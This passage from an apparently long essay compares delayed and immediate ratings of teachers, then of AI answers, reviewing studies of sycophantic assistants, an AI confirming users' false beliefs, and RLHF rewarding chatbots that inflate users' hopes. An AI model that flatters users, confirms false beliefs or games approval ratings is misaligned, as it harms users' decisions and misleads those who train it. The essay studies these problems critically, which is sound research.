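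A halo could make ratings look very stable even after graduates have forgotten almost everything specific. Suppose a form has ten questions, and half of the variation in answers to each question comes from a general liking for the teacher and half from an opinion on that particular point. Years later, the liking has not changed, but graduates have forgotten their specific opinions and replace them with guesses that vary just as much. Early and late answers to any single question would correlate .5. Averaging the ten answers reduces the variance due to specific opinions or guesses from .5 to .05 but leaves the variance due to liking at .5, so individuals' early and late averages would correlate .5 / (.5 + .05), or .91.

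Researchers could test whether graduates still remember what they saw in class by looking at the differences between each person's answers. A student who rated a teacher higher for clarity than for fairness should do so again years later if they still remember the class, but would be no more likely than anyone else to do so if they don't.

Graduates may also fill gaps in their memory with assumptions, such as that an organised teacher must have graded fairly. Marsh calls these implicit theories and notes that averaging ratings removes their effect only when students' assumptions differ. Shared assumptions might help explain why classmates in the longitudinal study agreed slightly more in their retrospective ratings than in their end-of-course ratings.

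*Comparing current and former student evaluations of course and instructor quality* (2009) reports two studies of communication students. Those who had taken an instructor's course more than one semester earlier gave lower ratings than current students, and their ratings differed more from one quality to another. If liking outlasts the details, a former student's answers to different questions should instead become more alike. The studies also partly supported the idea that current students rely more on the instructor's personal manner and former students more on circumstances such as the difficulty of the course.

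This counts against the halo explanation, but not decisively. The studies compared different people, and some of the former students were in advanced courses that required the introductory one, so they had all passed it and continued in the subject. Vague memories could also make a person's answers more random, which would look like a weaker halo.

### Results nobody can trace to a teacher

Perhaps graduates would change their ratings if they found out how well the teaching had worked, but they seldom find out. An engineer who struggles with vibration problems at work may have had a poor teacher, or may have been ill that term or never have liked the subject. The engineer can't take the course for the first time again, so can't find out what would have happened with a different teacher.

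A rational graduate should learn little about any one teacher from having a successful career. In the earlier example of 40 equally important teachers, one teacher's quality correlated about .16 with a graduate's success. If the graduate has no other evidence, being one standard deviation more successful than average should raise their estimate of that teacher by 0.16 standard deviations. If the standard deviation among teachers is about half a point on the rating scale, that is less than a tenth of a point.

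Students can also be careless about identifying who taught them. At the French institution that Garrouste and Le Saout studied, students chose their teaching assistant's name from a drop-down menu, and the first name always received many more evaluations than the others. These students had just taken the course, and it is harder for a graduate to credit someone for a skill several years later.

Ratings can change when a result arrives quickly and clearly belongs to one course, as they did among the students who failed in Rotterdam. Nimmer and Stone (1991), in *Effects of grading practices and time of rating on student ratings*, showed this in an experiment that varied whether grading was strict or lenient, and whether students rated the teaching after a lecture, after an exam or after learning their exam results. Grading affected the ratings, and the effect depended on when students gave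 them. Grading did not affect how much students learned, so differences in learning can't explain its effect on the ratings.

The rise in French ratings after grades came out is less convincing evidence on this point than it first appears. From 2008, students had to complete the form before they could see their grades, so most of those who rated after seeing them did so in the earlier years, when the form was optional and there were only 45 evaluations for every 100 grades. Garrouste and Le Saout also had no record of when grades came out, and assumed they came out on the day students submitted the most evaluations.

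Students learn mainly about themselves from their own exam results, and would learn much more about the teacher from the whole class's later results. Suppose that a university assigns students to teachers at random, and that the teacher accounts for 5% of the variation in marks in the next course. One student's mark then has a correlation of √.05, or .22, with the teacher's true effect. Averaging over 25 students reduces the other 95% to 3.8%, so the class's average mark has a correlation of √(.05 / .088), or .75, with that effect. Graduates hardly ever see this average, although their university could calculate it.

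### Changes that cancel out

Individual ratings did change a good deal in Overall and Marsh's study, as the correlation of .59 shows, but averaging can hide changes that go in opposite directions. A nurse who uses pharmacology every day may come to rate the lecturer higher, while a classmate who went into hospital management rates the lecturer lower.

This can keep class averages stable only if usefulness differs more between classmates than between courses. If nearly everybody in a course went on to use the material, most of their ratings would rise, and so would the average. Averages should therefore be most stable in general courses whose students enter many different jobs, and least stable in specialised courses that lead to a single job.

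Whether a person's rating rose or fell should also depend on what happened to that person. If graduates who used the material raised their ratings and the others lowered theirs, averaging has hidden real changes of mind. If use of the material doesn't predict the direction of change, many of the changes may be noise or come from something else, such as a new view of strict teachers.

Cancellation is also compatible with the other explanations, since a student who keeps an old opinion of a teacher's clarity could still rate the value of the course differently. For the questions usually found on rating forms, the most likely combination is that students saw most of what mattered and later learned little that could change their minds. The evidence for an enduring halo is weaker, because the experiments that demonstrate halo most clearly did not follow people for years.

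### An experiment to separate the explanations

Nimmer and Stone's design could work over a longer period. Researchers would need a large course in which a university randomly assigns students to one of many teachers, a later course that builds on it, and end-of-term ratings that they can match to individual students. Three years later, they would invite the former students to rate their teachers again. A computer would assign people to one of four groups only after they opened the survey, so the groups would not differ in who chose to start.

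One group would only rate the teacher again. A second would first watch ten minutes of recordings from the original classes. A third would first see their own marks in the later course, and a fourth would see how all of the teacher's students did in that course compared with the other teachers' students. The table gives the changes to expect in two of these groups, relative to the first group.

| Why ratings barely change | After watching the recordings | After seeing how the teacher's students did |
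|---|---|---|
| Students had already seen what the form asks about | Little change | Answers about usefulness may change, but not answers about clarity |
| Graduates repeat an old verdict | Ratings change as people judge afresh | Little change, unless the news makes them think again |
| A general liking decides every answer | Little change, because the liking affects how they watch | All answers stay the same, or all move together, even on whether the teacher was punctual |
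| Outcome information never reached them | Little change | Ratings rise for teachers with good results and fall for teachers with poor ones |

Researchers could compare people's own marks with the changes in their ratings. If people with high marks raised their ratings whichever teacher they had, they would probably be crediting the teacher with their own success. To test whether rises and falls in ratings cancelled out, researchers would also ask everyone whether they had used the material.

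Some findings would remain ambiguous. People who watch the recordings might judge the teacher afresh but give the same rating, which would look as if they hadn't reconsidered. People who have just read that a teacher's students did badly may think the researchers expect a lower rating. As a check, researchers could show the students' results to strangers and ask them to guess how clearly the teacher explained things. If the strangers' guesses followed the results as closely as the former students' ratings did, the former students might be guessing too.

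Researchers would normally need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between them. Knowing everybody's early rating would reduce that to about 260 per group, because early ratings correlate at .59 with late ones and so account for 35% of their variation. If 35% of people responded, as in Britain's Graduate Outcomes survey, researchers would have to invite about 730 per group, or 2,900 across four groups. They would also need dozens of teachers, because all the students of one teacher would see the same class results, and with only five or six teachers, one unusual teacher could decide the outcome.

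## Does agreement over time show that the first ratings were right?

Agreement over time shows that students keep their opinions of a teacher, but those opinions could have been mistaken from the start. Stable ratings are evidence against some sources of error, such as bad moods at the end of term. However, at two universities that randomly assigned students to classes, students whose teachers had higher end-of-term ratings tended to do worse in other courses, mostly later ones.

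### The case that it does

In Overall and Marsh's study, the early and late class averages correlated .83. Marsh and Hocevar say that this result counters critics' prediction that students would judge their teachers differently once they had to use what they had learned. If a popular teacher had left students badly prepared, the students had a chance to find out before the second rating and could have marked the teacher down.

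Agreement over time is part of a broader argument by Marsh, who checks ratings against many imperfect measures of good teaching to see whether the results fit together. In *Making Students' Evaluations of Teaching Effectiveness Effective*, Marsh and Roche (1997) count the long-term stability of ratings and the agreement between current and former students as support for validity. They also note that ratings are related to exam results, teachers' opinions of their own teaching and what trained observers see in class.

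Exam results are the best evidence here because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the teacher. Kulik describes Peter Cohen's 1981 review of 68 courses. In each course, several teachers taught separate classes, and all the students took the same final exam. On average, classes' exam scores correlated .43 with their overall ratings of the teacher.

Alumni opinions are weaker evidence, because former students may share whatever bias affected current ones. Marsh and Roche cite a 1985 comparison in which teachers' self-evaluations correlated .34 with current students' ratings and .31 with former students' ratings. Teachers are not neutral judges of themselves, but the comparison gives no sign that students' opinions had moved closer to their teachers' over time.

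Centra's alumni study correlated students' opinions of teachers with graduates' opinions, so it supports only the conclusion that ratings are fairly permanent. From that, a tenure committee could conclude only that graduates would probably still admire a highly rated teacher. Centra went further and concluded that ratings partly reflect the long-term effects of teaching. If he is right, the committee could also argue that the teacher had done students lasting good.

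### How a stable rating can be mostly wrong

Suppose that class-average ratings differ between teachers for three unrelated reasons. Teaching quality accounts for .2 of the variation, a lasting bias for .6 and passing noise for the other .2. The bias might be students' preference for confident lecturers, whether or not they teach well. Years later, the quality of the original teaching and the bias are the same, but the noise is new. Early and late ratings correlate .2 + .6, or .8. A rating's correlation with quality is the square root of quality's share of the variation, so early and late ratings each correlate only √.2, or about .45, with quality.

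If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the early and late ratings would rank about 80% of pairs of teachers in the same order. But either set would rank the better teacher higher in only about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Other combinations of quality and bias would produce exactly the same stability:

| Teaching quality | Lasting bias | Passing noise | Correlation of early with late ratings | Correlation of ratings with quality |
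|---|---|---|---|---|
| .8 | 0 | .2 | .8 | .89 |
| .5 | .3 | .2 | .8 | .71 |
| .2 | .6 | .2 | .8 | .45 |
| 0 | .8 | .2 | .8 | 0 |

A correlation of .8 over time therefore puts an upper limit on validity but no lower one. If the bias favoured teachers who taught badly, ratings could be negatively related to quality. Asking twice and averaging the answers would not help much. In the original example, it would halve the noise and raise the correlation with quality from .45 to .47.

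Marsh is still right to count stability in favour of ratings. Someone might begin by thinking it equally likely that ratings mainly reflect good teaching, a lasting bias or passing moods. If the probability that ratings would be stable is 90% in each of the first two cases but only 20% in the third, learning that they are stable should raise this person's probability for good teaching from 33% to 45%. But the probability of a lasting bias also rises to 45%, so researchers need evidence that does not come from students' opinions to decide between the two.

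### Calculus at the US Air Force Academy

One source of such evidence is how students do in later courses. Kornell and Hausman (2016) review this research in *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* and list what an ideal study would need: real university ratings, compulsory follow-on courses, random assignment of students to teachers, and the same objective tests for everyone taking a course. They found only two studies that had all of these.

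*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The registrar spreads women and recruited athletes evenly across sections of the compulsory courses, then assigns the other students at random. Calculus professors all use the same syllabus and exam, and each professor marks one question for every student, so a generous marker cannot raise the scores of just one section. Students must then take further courses in mathematics, physics and engineering that build on calculus, even if they plan to specialise in the humanities.

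For each calculus professor, Carrell and West estimated how much better or worse students did than their earlier records would predict, first in calculus and then in the follow-on courses. In both cases, a professor one standard deviation above average raised students' marks by about 0.05 standard deviations. But professors who ranked higher on the calculus estimate tended to rank lower on the follow-on estimate, with a correlation of −.68 between the two rankings.

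End-of-term ratings of how effectively the professor had helped students learn correlated .36 with the ranking by calculus results and −.31 with the ranking by results in later courses. The professor whose students did worst in the later courses had the sixth-best ratings. Carrell and West reported results for six rating questions, including how clear the instruction was and how much students thought they had learned. On all six, the students of higher-rated professors did worse later, although three of these relationships were significant only at the 10% level.

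With 91 professors, a correlation of −.31 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of −.48 to −.11. The −.68 is less reliable than it looks because it compares uncertain estimates for individual professors. Carrell and West's model also estimates directly how the two effects vary together. Those estimates imply a correlation of only about −.15, and they are so uncertain that the true relationship could be strong in either direction. The evidence that professors did not get higher ratings for their students' later success is therefore stronger than the evidence that professors who are good for one exam are bad for the next.

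In an earlier version of the paper, Carrell and West also wrote that ratings in all the other subjects were "poor predictors" of achievement in follow-on courses. This is a weaker claim than saying that high ratings are a bad sign.

The effects were also too small for students to notice. A professor's effect of 0.05 standard deviations accounts for 0.25% of the variation in later marks, far less than the 5% assumed in the earlier example of what graduates could learn from class results. On Carrell and West's figures, the average later mark of one class of 20 would correlate only about .20 with its calculus professor's true effect. Former students could therefore give the professor the same rating after taking all the follow-on courses, even if the professor had left them slightly worse prepared.

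Later marks are not a perfect measure of teaching either. Carrell and West suggest that students who did badly in calculus may have worked harder afterwards to make up for it. If so, some professors would get credit for effort that students made because of a disappointing grade.

### A similar result in Milan

The other study comes from Bocconi University, a private Italian university that teaches economics, management and law. *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) followed about 1,200 students who entered in 1998. The university randomly assigned them to a class for each compulsory course, and everyone on the same degree programme took the same exam. Students rated their teachers anonymously before the exam, usually in the last week of term.

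In a 2011 version of the paper, Braga and colleagues compared 230 classes by their students' grades in other compulsory courses, most taken later but some in the same term. A teacher who was one standard deviation more effective by this measure raised students' grades in those courses by 0.086 standard deviations. The average gap between a course's best and worst teachers was 0.23 standard deviations, which the researchers estimated was worth about 14 euros a month in starting pay. Another version from the same year put the gap at 0.43, so its size depends on how it is calculated.

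Students gave the more effective teachers lower ratings. Teachers who were one standard deviation more effective were rated, on average, about half a standard deviation lower for overall teaching quality, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the teacher's own exam got higher ratings.

That last result is less reliable than its equivalent at the Air Force Academy, because Bocconi's teachers usually marked their own students' exams. A lenient marker could produce high marks without good teaching. This is less of a problem for the results in other courses, where other teachers normally marked the exams.

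Braga and colleagues also considered whether students had worked harder after a bad teacher. When they took each student's previous grades into account, their estimates for the teachers changed little. They could not see whether students had attended a different class than the one assigned. But when they left out courses where some classes were much more crowded than others, a possible sign of switching, the results did not change much.

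Kornell and Hausman conclude from the two studies that highly rated teachers contributed more to performance on end-of-course tests and less to performance in later courses. This makes Cohen's correlation of .43 between ratings and exam results less reassuring, because students may be able to judge how well a teacher is preparing them for the final exam but not for the next course.

### Would students see it differently later?

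Whether waiting would help depends on why students gave the more effective teachers low ratings. Kornell and Hausman suspect that these teachers made their courses difficult in useful ways. For example, practising several types of mathematics problem together, instead of one type at a time, makes students do worse during practice but better on a later test. Students usually notice the difficulty and conclude that they are learning less. Kornell and Hausman present this explanation as speculation, and point out that a badly organised lecture is difficult without being useful.

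Braga and colleagues offer a more precise version, a model in which some teachers drill students for the exam and others teach the subject in a way that takes effort to follow. Students rate a teacher by their grade minus the burden of the effort, which is greater for weaker students.

With invented numbers, suppose that drilling gives every student a grade worth 1 and requires no effort from them. With the demanding teacher, students get a grade equal to their effort, e, but the effort takes e² / 2a off what they gain, where a is their ability. They do best by choosing an effort equal to their ability. A student with an ability of 3 gets a grade of 3, less 1.5 for the effort, and prefers the demanding teacher because the remaining 1.5 is more than the 1 from drilling. A student with an ability of 1 gets a grade of 1, less 0.5 for the effort, and prefers the drill. In line with the model,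 Braga and colleagues found that ratings matched effectiveness better in classes with more high-ability students.

In this model, students rate the teacher after making the effort but before receiving all the benefits. Suppose understanding the subject later turns out to be worth another 1 to the weaker student. The demanding teacher was then worth 1.5 in total and the drill still only 1, so a graduate who added everything up would now prefer the demanding teacher. If graduates do this, demanding teachers' ratings should rise, especially among weaker students. But graduates would have to notice the benefit and credit it to the right teacher, which is hard when the benefit is small and they have had dozens of teachers.

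Delay might also remove some influences unrelated to teaching. For example, Bocconi's students gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days. A second survey on another day could help average out the effect of weather, but not the effect of a lasting dislike of hard work.

### The defenders' reply and later studies

Marsh and Roche wrote before either study, but their argument applies to both. They reject test results as the only proper standard for teaching, and say that researchers should also look at students' motivation, study habits and career aspirations. Marks in the next course are a better standard than marks in the current one, but they would still not show that a teacher had persuaded someone to become an engineer. Benton and Ryalls (2016), in *Challenging Misconceptions About Student Ratings of Instruction*, defend ratings as one of many sources of evidence, because students see what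 happens in the classroom on many occasions.

This is a good defence of asking students whether a teacher was organised or returned work on time, but a less convincing one of using ratings to measure learning. At the Air Force Academy, higher ratings even on the question about how much students had learned were associated with worse performance in later courses.

Later research has reproduced only part of the pattern. *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021) also studied students whom a college had randomly assigned to instructors, across a wide range of subjects. Instructors who raised their students' scores on a common final exam also raised their performance in the follow-on course, whereas Carrell and West had found no such benefit. But instructors whom students liked and considered easy were particularly harmful to later performance. That harm may come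 from the low demands, so it does not show that being liked is a bad sign in itself.

Education Next's *First-of-its-kind study measures college instructor quality* describes another study, which looked at two consecutive college mathematics courses. In online classes, an effective instructor in the first course raised test scores by 0.14 standard deviations in that course and 0.05 in the next. Students' end-of-course evaluations did not distinguish effective instructors from ineffective ones. The evidence that popular teachers harm later learning is therefore mixed, but none of these studies found that high ratings identify the teachers who help students most in later courses.

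### The missing comparison

All of these results concern end-of-term ratings. None of the studies combined delayed ratings with later performance for the same teachers. Neither Carrell and West nor Braga and colleagues had delayed ratings, though both had later marks. Overall and Marsh had delayed ratings but compared them only with earlier ratings.

The correlation of .83 between early and late ratings does not establish how late ratings relate to later performance. If a is the correlation between early and late ratings, and b is the correlation between early ratings and later performance, the correlation between late ratings and later performance must lie between ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). With a at .83 and b at −.31, the range is −.79 to +.27. If b were zero, the range would be −.56 to +.56. Late ratings could therefore be moderately valid even if they closely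 resembled early ratings that were not valid at all. The top of either range is unrealistic, though, because every difference in late ratings that early ratings could not predict would have to reflect later performance, with no noise.

Bocconi could have made the comparison with little extra work, because it already surveyed its graduates a year to eighteen months after they finished. Braga and colleagues matched the answers of almost 60% of the students to university records. The survey covered jobs and pay. If it had also included a question about each compulsory course, a typical management class would have had more than 50 late ratings, enough for a reliable average. The early forms were anonymous, so researchers could have compared early and late ratings for each class but not for each student.

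If ratings rose over time for the teachers whose students did well later, the critics would be partly right, and a university would have a reason to wait. If late ratings were as poorly related to later performance as early ones, the stability of ratings would come largely from something other than the learning that helps students later, and waiting would be a waste of time. A study to test this would not need a very large number of teachers, because early and late ratings share most of their random variation. With 91 teachers, as at the Air Force Academy, and a correlation of .83 between early and late ratings, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a change in the correlation with later performance from −.31 to −.14.

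## Do people change their ratings of AI answers later?

People sometimes change their ratings of an AI answer after using it, but the study most similar to asking students about the same course twice covers only eight people and 71 conversations. Larger studies have followed people for days or weeks, but mostly asked about something other than the original answer.

Later evidence about AI comes in three forms. The first is a second rating of the same answer, like a graduate's new rating of an old course. The second is a rating of the assistant or the latest conversation by someone who has used the assistant many times, like a student's rating of a third course with the same teacher. The third is a measured outcome, such as how lonely people are or how well they write after using the AI. The equivalent for teachers is students' marks in later courses. The three forms can give different results.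 For example, a shopper might go further into debt while still thinking a chatbot's advice on cameras was excellent and liking the chatbot more every week.

### Asking again when an email arrives

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension that collects two ratings of the same conversation. When someone finishes talking to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel or homework, a pop-up asks them to rate the conversation from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, accuracy, relevance, trust, clarity and harmfulness. The extension then checks their Gmail for a related message. For example, if a student asks for cheap places to visit and later receives a booking confirmation, BITE asks whether the conversation influenced the booking and whether the student would now rate the conversation differently.

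Eight people used the extension for two weeks. All were under 35, and five were students. They had 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework, and rated 71 of the conversations a second time.

| Quality | Change at the second rating | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Mostly down | .045 |
| Clarity | Similar or slightly lower, with some large changes | .068 |
| Harmfulness | Little change, always towards more harm | .083 |
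| Relevance | Slightly down on average | Not significant |
| Accuracy | Large changes in both directions | Not significant |

In another version of the paper, the average change in trust is +0.38 points, which is a fall because each change is calculated as the first rating minus the second. That version describes the result as a rise, with 80% of revisions going up, but a fall fits better with the harmfulness ratings, which changed only for the worse.

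Many ratings probably stayed the same, but how many is unclear. The 80–20 split between falls and rises was statistically significant, which in a simple binomial test requires at least 15 revisions. If the test counted each revision separately, at most 56 of the 71 trust ratings (79%) stayed the same.

### What made people think again

In interviews, participants mostly attributed their revisions to things they had done or found out. Some had run code that the AI wrote. An estate agent had been completely sure about a policy because a chatbot had described it to her. After someone replied to her email, she checked another source and found the policy was no longer in force. Others were reminded by chance, such as by a colleague's message that touched on the same subject.

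Checking an answer could also raise its rating. A teaching assistant discussed a school project with an AI, read several papers on the subject, and then raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy from "very" to "extremely". Another participant said that what people do with the time matters, as well as the time itself.

These explanations support Parthasarathy's reason for waiting, which was to get information about outcomes, more than Jacobs's hope that emotions would settle. They also suggest why ratings of AI answers might change more than ratings of teachers. The estate agent found out about her mistake quickly and could trace it to one answer. An engineer who struggles with vibration problems years after a physics course is seldom as sure whom to blame.

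However, Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell better judgement from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Someone whose hotel turns out to be noisy may decide the recommendation was always doubtful, even if every review had called it quiet.

### Which conversations got a second rating

The other 111 conversations never got a second rating. BITE could not detect what people did in person or on their phones, or anything that happened after the two weeks ended. It also could not detect when people ignored advice, because that does not produce an email.

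This could make trust appear to fall even if nobody learned anything. People are more likely to act on answers they trust, and some of those answers will have high first ratings partly by chance. Their second ratings should then be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose that first and second ratings correlate .59, as individual students' ratings did in Overall and Marsh's study, and that the answers people acted on started half a standard deviation above average. Their second ratings would be about .3 standard deviations above average (.59 × .5). If the standard deviation is one point, trust would fall by 0.2 points, about half the observed fall.

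BITE's method of matching emails with conversations adds another distortion. In one description, it divides the number of different words that the two texts share by the number that appear in either, and asks for a second rating if the result is above 0.5. An email with 100 different words could never match a conversation with 300, because even if the conversation contained every word in the email, the score would be only 0.33. A short booking confirmation would therefore usually fail to match, and an email that the AI had drafted and the person had pasted in would be much more likely to match.

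The statistical evidence is also weak. If six qualities varied independently and none really changed, there would be a 26% chance that at least one would produce a p-value below .05. The 71 pairs came from eight people, about nine each, so one participant who was growing wary of AI could account for much of the fall. Asking people whether they would now rate a conversation differently also encourages them to say yes. The survey that asked Japanese trainee teachers how much their opinion of a course had changed had the same problem.

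A fall in the average also doesn't show whether the answers kept their order, as Adams and the other invented teachers did in case A. If trust fell equally for every answer, someone choosing between two answers would make the same choice with either set of ratings.

*Optimized but Unowned* (2026), a study of goals written by AI, describes a follow-up that avoids some of these problems. Two weeks after the first session, the researchers contacted all the participants again, whether or not they had acted on their goals. Participants wrote down what they remembered of each goal before seeing the original wording. Then they reported whether they had acted on it and rated their commitment to it again. Commitment to a goal differs from a judgement of an answer's quality, but researchers could ask about quality in the same way.

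To find out how much of any change in ratings came from using the answer, researchers could ask a random half of the participants to rate it again the next day, before most had acted on it, and the other half after two weeks.

### Approval from people the AI may have misled

Far more data exist on single ratings, because chatbots let users give a conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations in which the AI might displace the user's own judgement by confirming false beliefs, making moral judgements for the user, or taking over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner.

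Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it isn't just because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about software.

Part of the link may come from how Sharma and colleagues classified conversations. They used an AI model to rate how far a user was handing over decisions, and their descriptions of such users include people who replied "perfect" to a draft and sent it. Someone who replies "perfect" is also likely to click the thumbs-up. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A model that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only when the human had chosen "severe".

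Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. Here the ratings differed:

| What the conversation suggested | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief, and often acted on it | Above average |
| The user had acted on the AI's guidance against their own values | Well below average |
| The user had adopted a moral judgement that was not really their own | Well below average |

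The model identified regret only from what users wrote in the same conversation, such as "I can't believe I listened to what you said". In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, it found signs that users had acted against their own values in about 270 (0.018%). Typically, the user had sent a romantic interest or relative a message written by the AI, then returned to say that the message had gone badly and hadn't sounded like them.

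Sharma and colleagues' method almost guaranteed low ratings for these conversations. They could detect regret only if users complained to the AI, and people who have just complained are unlikely to click the thumbs-up. They missed users who regretted a message but never mentioned it, or who complained in a new conversation. They also didn't compare the same person's ratings before and after the regret. Their study is cross-sectional, like Centra's comparison of students with alumni, so it can't show how many users would change a favourable rating if asked again.

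The ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative. Some of these users had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and several suffered financially or socially as a result. Most still believed what the AI had confirmed, and conversations like theirs got more approval than average. A second rating a month later might have been just as favourable, because an outcome changes a person's rating only if they recognise it as bad and connect it with the answer.

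Developers can use ratings like these in RLHF. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic model trained to predict which answers people prefer, using 360 invented prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement. Using the model to select the best of up to 32 answers barely changed the share of such answers. The model did not filter them out, though it favoured them less strongly than the thumbs-up ratings might suggest.

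### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. If experience corrected people's first impressions, their ratings of a sycophantic assistant should fall over time. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested this with 1,364 Americans. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations where they might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

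People found the sycophantic assistant more understanding and more helpful than the other two, felt better after talking to it, and were more inclined to follow its advice. Over the three weeks, they felt increasingly understood by it. The neutral assistant's users also felt more understood, but the increase was smaller. Other ratings stayed level or fell slightly, so three weeks of use did not correct people's early approval.

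But the participants had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Three weeks may be too short to regret losing a friend, and each time they rated only that day's conversation, not the previous week's advice. They also could not switch to another assistant.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three assistants and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

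### When ratings rise with use

Ratings rose more clearly over a shorter period. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Some used an assistant that remembered earlier conversations, some used one that had information from a survey they had filled in, and the rest used one with no personal information. Ratings of usefulness and competence rose by about 0.14 points a day in all three groups, or just over half a point from the first day to the fifth. People also felt closer to the AI.

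Ratings of how appropriate the AI's responses were did not change. If people had simply come to like the AI more, and this had influenced all their ratings, these should have risen too. People may instead have learned how to get useful answers from the AI, or got used to asking it for advice.

On the last day, participants also reported how much they regretted their decisions during the study and the information they had shared. Personalisation made no significant difference to their regret. But people who had talked about setting boundaries with a relative only the day before could hardly know yet whether they would regret it.

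The same 992 people answered every day, so the rise in Akbulut and colleagues' study can't have come from dissatisfied people leaving. In ordinary use, average ratings could rise for that reason. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on two surveys of people who used Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using it, and people who had used it more intensively at first were more likely to continue. If four users rate a chatbot 5, 5, 4 and 2, and the one who gave it a 2 leaves, the average rises from 4.0 to 4.7 although nobody has changed their mind.

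In the month-long trial described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that tried to build a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations by an average of 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided doing so. This difference shrank as people had more conversations.

### Whether people were better off

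Following advice is another sign of approval, but it doesn't show that the advice helped. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain, some of whom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Later, 75% of them said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, about 60% said they had done so even for serious problems and high-stakes advice, and the researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and two weeks later. The advice had no significant lasting effect on well-being compared with casual conversation.

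This is good evidence against a large average benefit. If half the participants had received advice and half had chatted casually, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations. But if the advice helped one person in ten by half a standard deviation and did nothing for the others, the average effect would be 0.05, which the trial would probably miss. Good advice for some people and bad advice for others could also cancel out, as when nurses and hospital managers changed their opinions of a pharmacology lecturer in opposite directions.

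Studies of repeated use have not found a general gain either. After three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being between users of the sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants. Users of the sycophantic assistant, which had the best ratings, were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent about as much time with other people, but now felt almost as well understood by the AI as by friends and family, which may have made those relationships seem less special.

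The relationship-building AI in the month-long trial did not improve people's psychological or social health, despite its early effect on their mood. Taking AI away may even help some people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break made people less lonely and more sociable. However, participants knew which group they were in, and those who expected a break from technology to do them good may have reported that it did.

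Ratings can also fail to match outcomes within a single session. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of an assistant, including an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet people found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. When 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the four, the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions.

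The objective assistant resembles the strict teachers whom graduates in Tabriz said they had come to appreciate. People might forgive its manner if they later discovered that it had been right to disagree with them, but Naveed and Fain asked participants for their opinions before they had much chance to find out.

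## Would training AI on later judgements work better?

Training AI on later judgements has worked better in experiments where raters saw the results of the AI's advice. But the evidence comes mainly from small models and simulated shoppers, and nobody in the main experiments had to wait for an outcome. Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), replaces the usual rating at the end of a conversation with one that the rater gives after seeing a simulated result.

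### What a shopper expects and what a shopper gets

A shopper who rates a chatbot straight after a conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and bases much of that guess on what the chatbot said. Training the chatbot on such ratings therefore rewards it for raising hopes as well as for giving good advice. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it.

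Liang and colleagues define utility as how well things go for the user after the conversation, with later benefits counting for less:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the user does, θ is what the user wants, r is the resulting benefit, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Let EU(s, z; θ) be the average utility for a user who leaves the conversation in state of mind z when the world is really in state s. The two values are then:

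- **Foresight value:** the average of EU(s, z; θ) over possible states of the world, weighted by the user's own beliefs, b(s | z).
- **Hindsight value:** the same average, weighted by the probabilities P(s | w) from a world model, which is a model that predicts what will happen. The information w that it uses leaves out the conversation.

The user's state of mind appears in both because it determines what the user buys. Under hindsight, a chatbot can still score better by changing the user's decision, but only if the new decision turns out better. Making the user more optimistic about the same decision no longer helps.

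### Buying an 8K television

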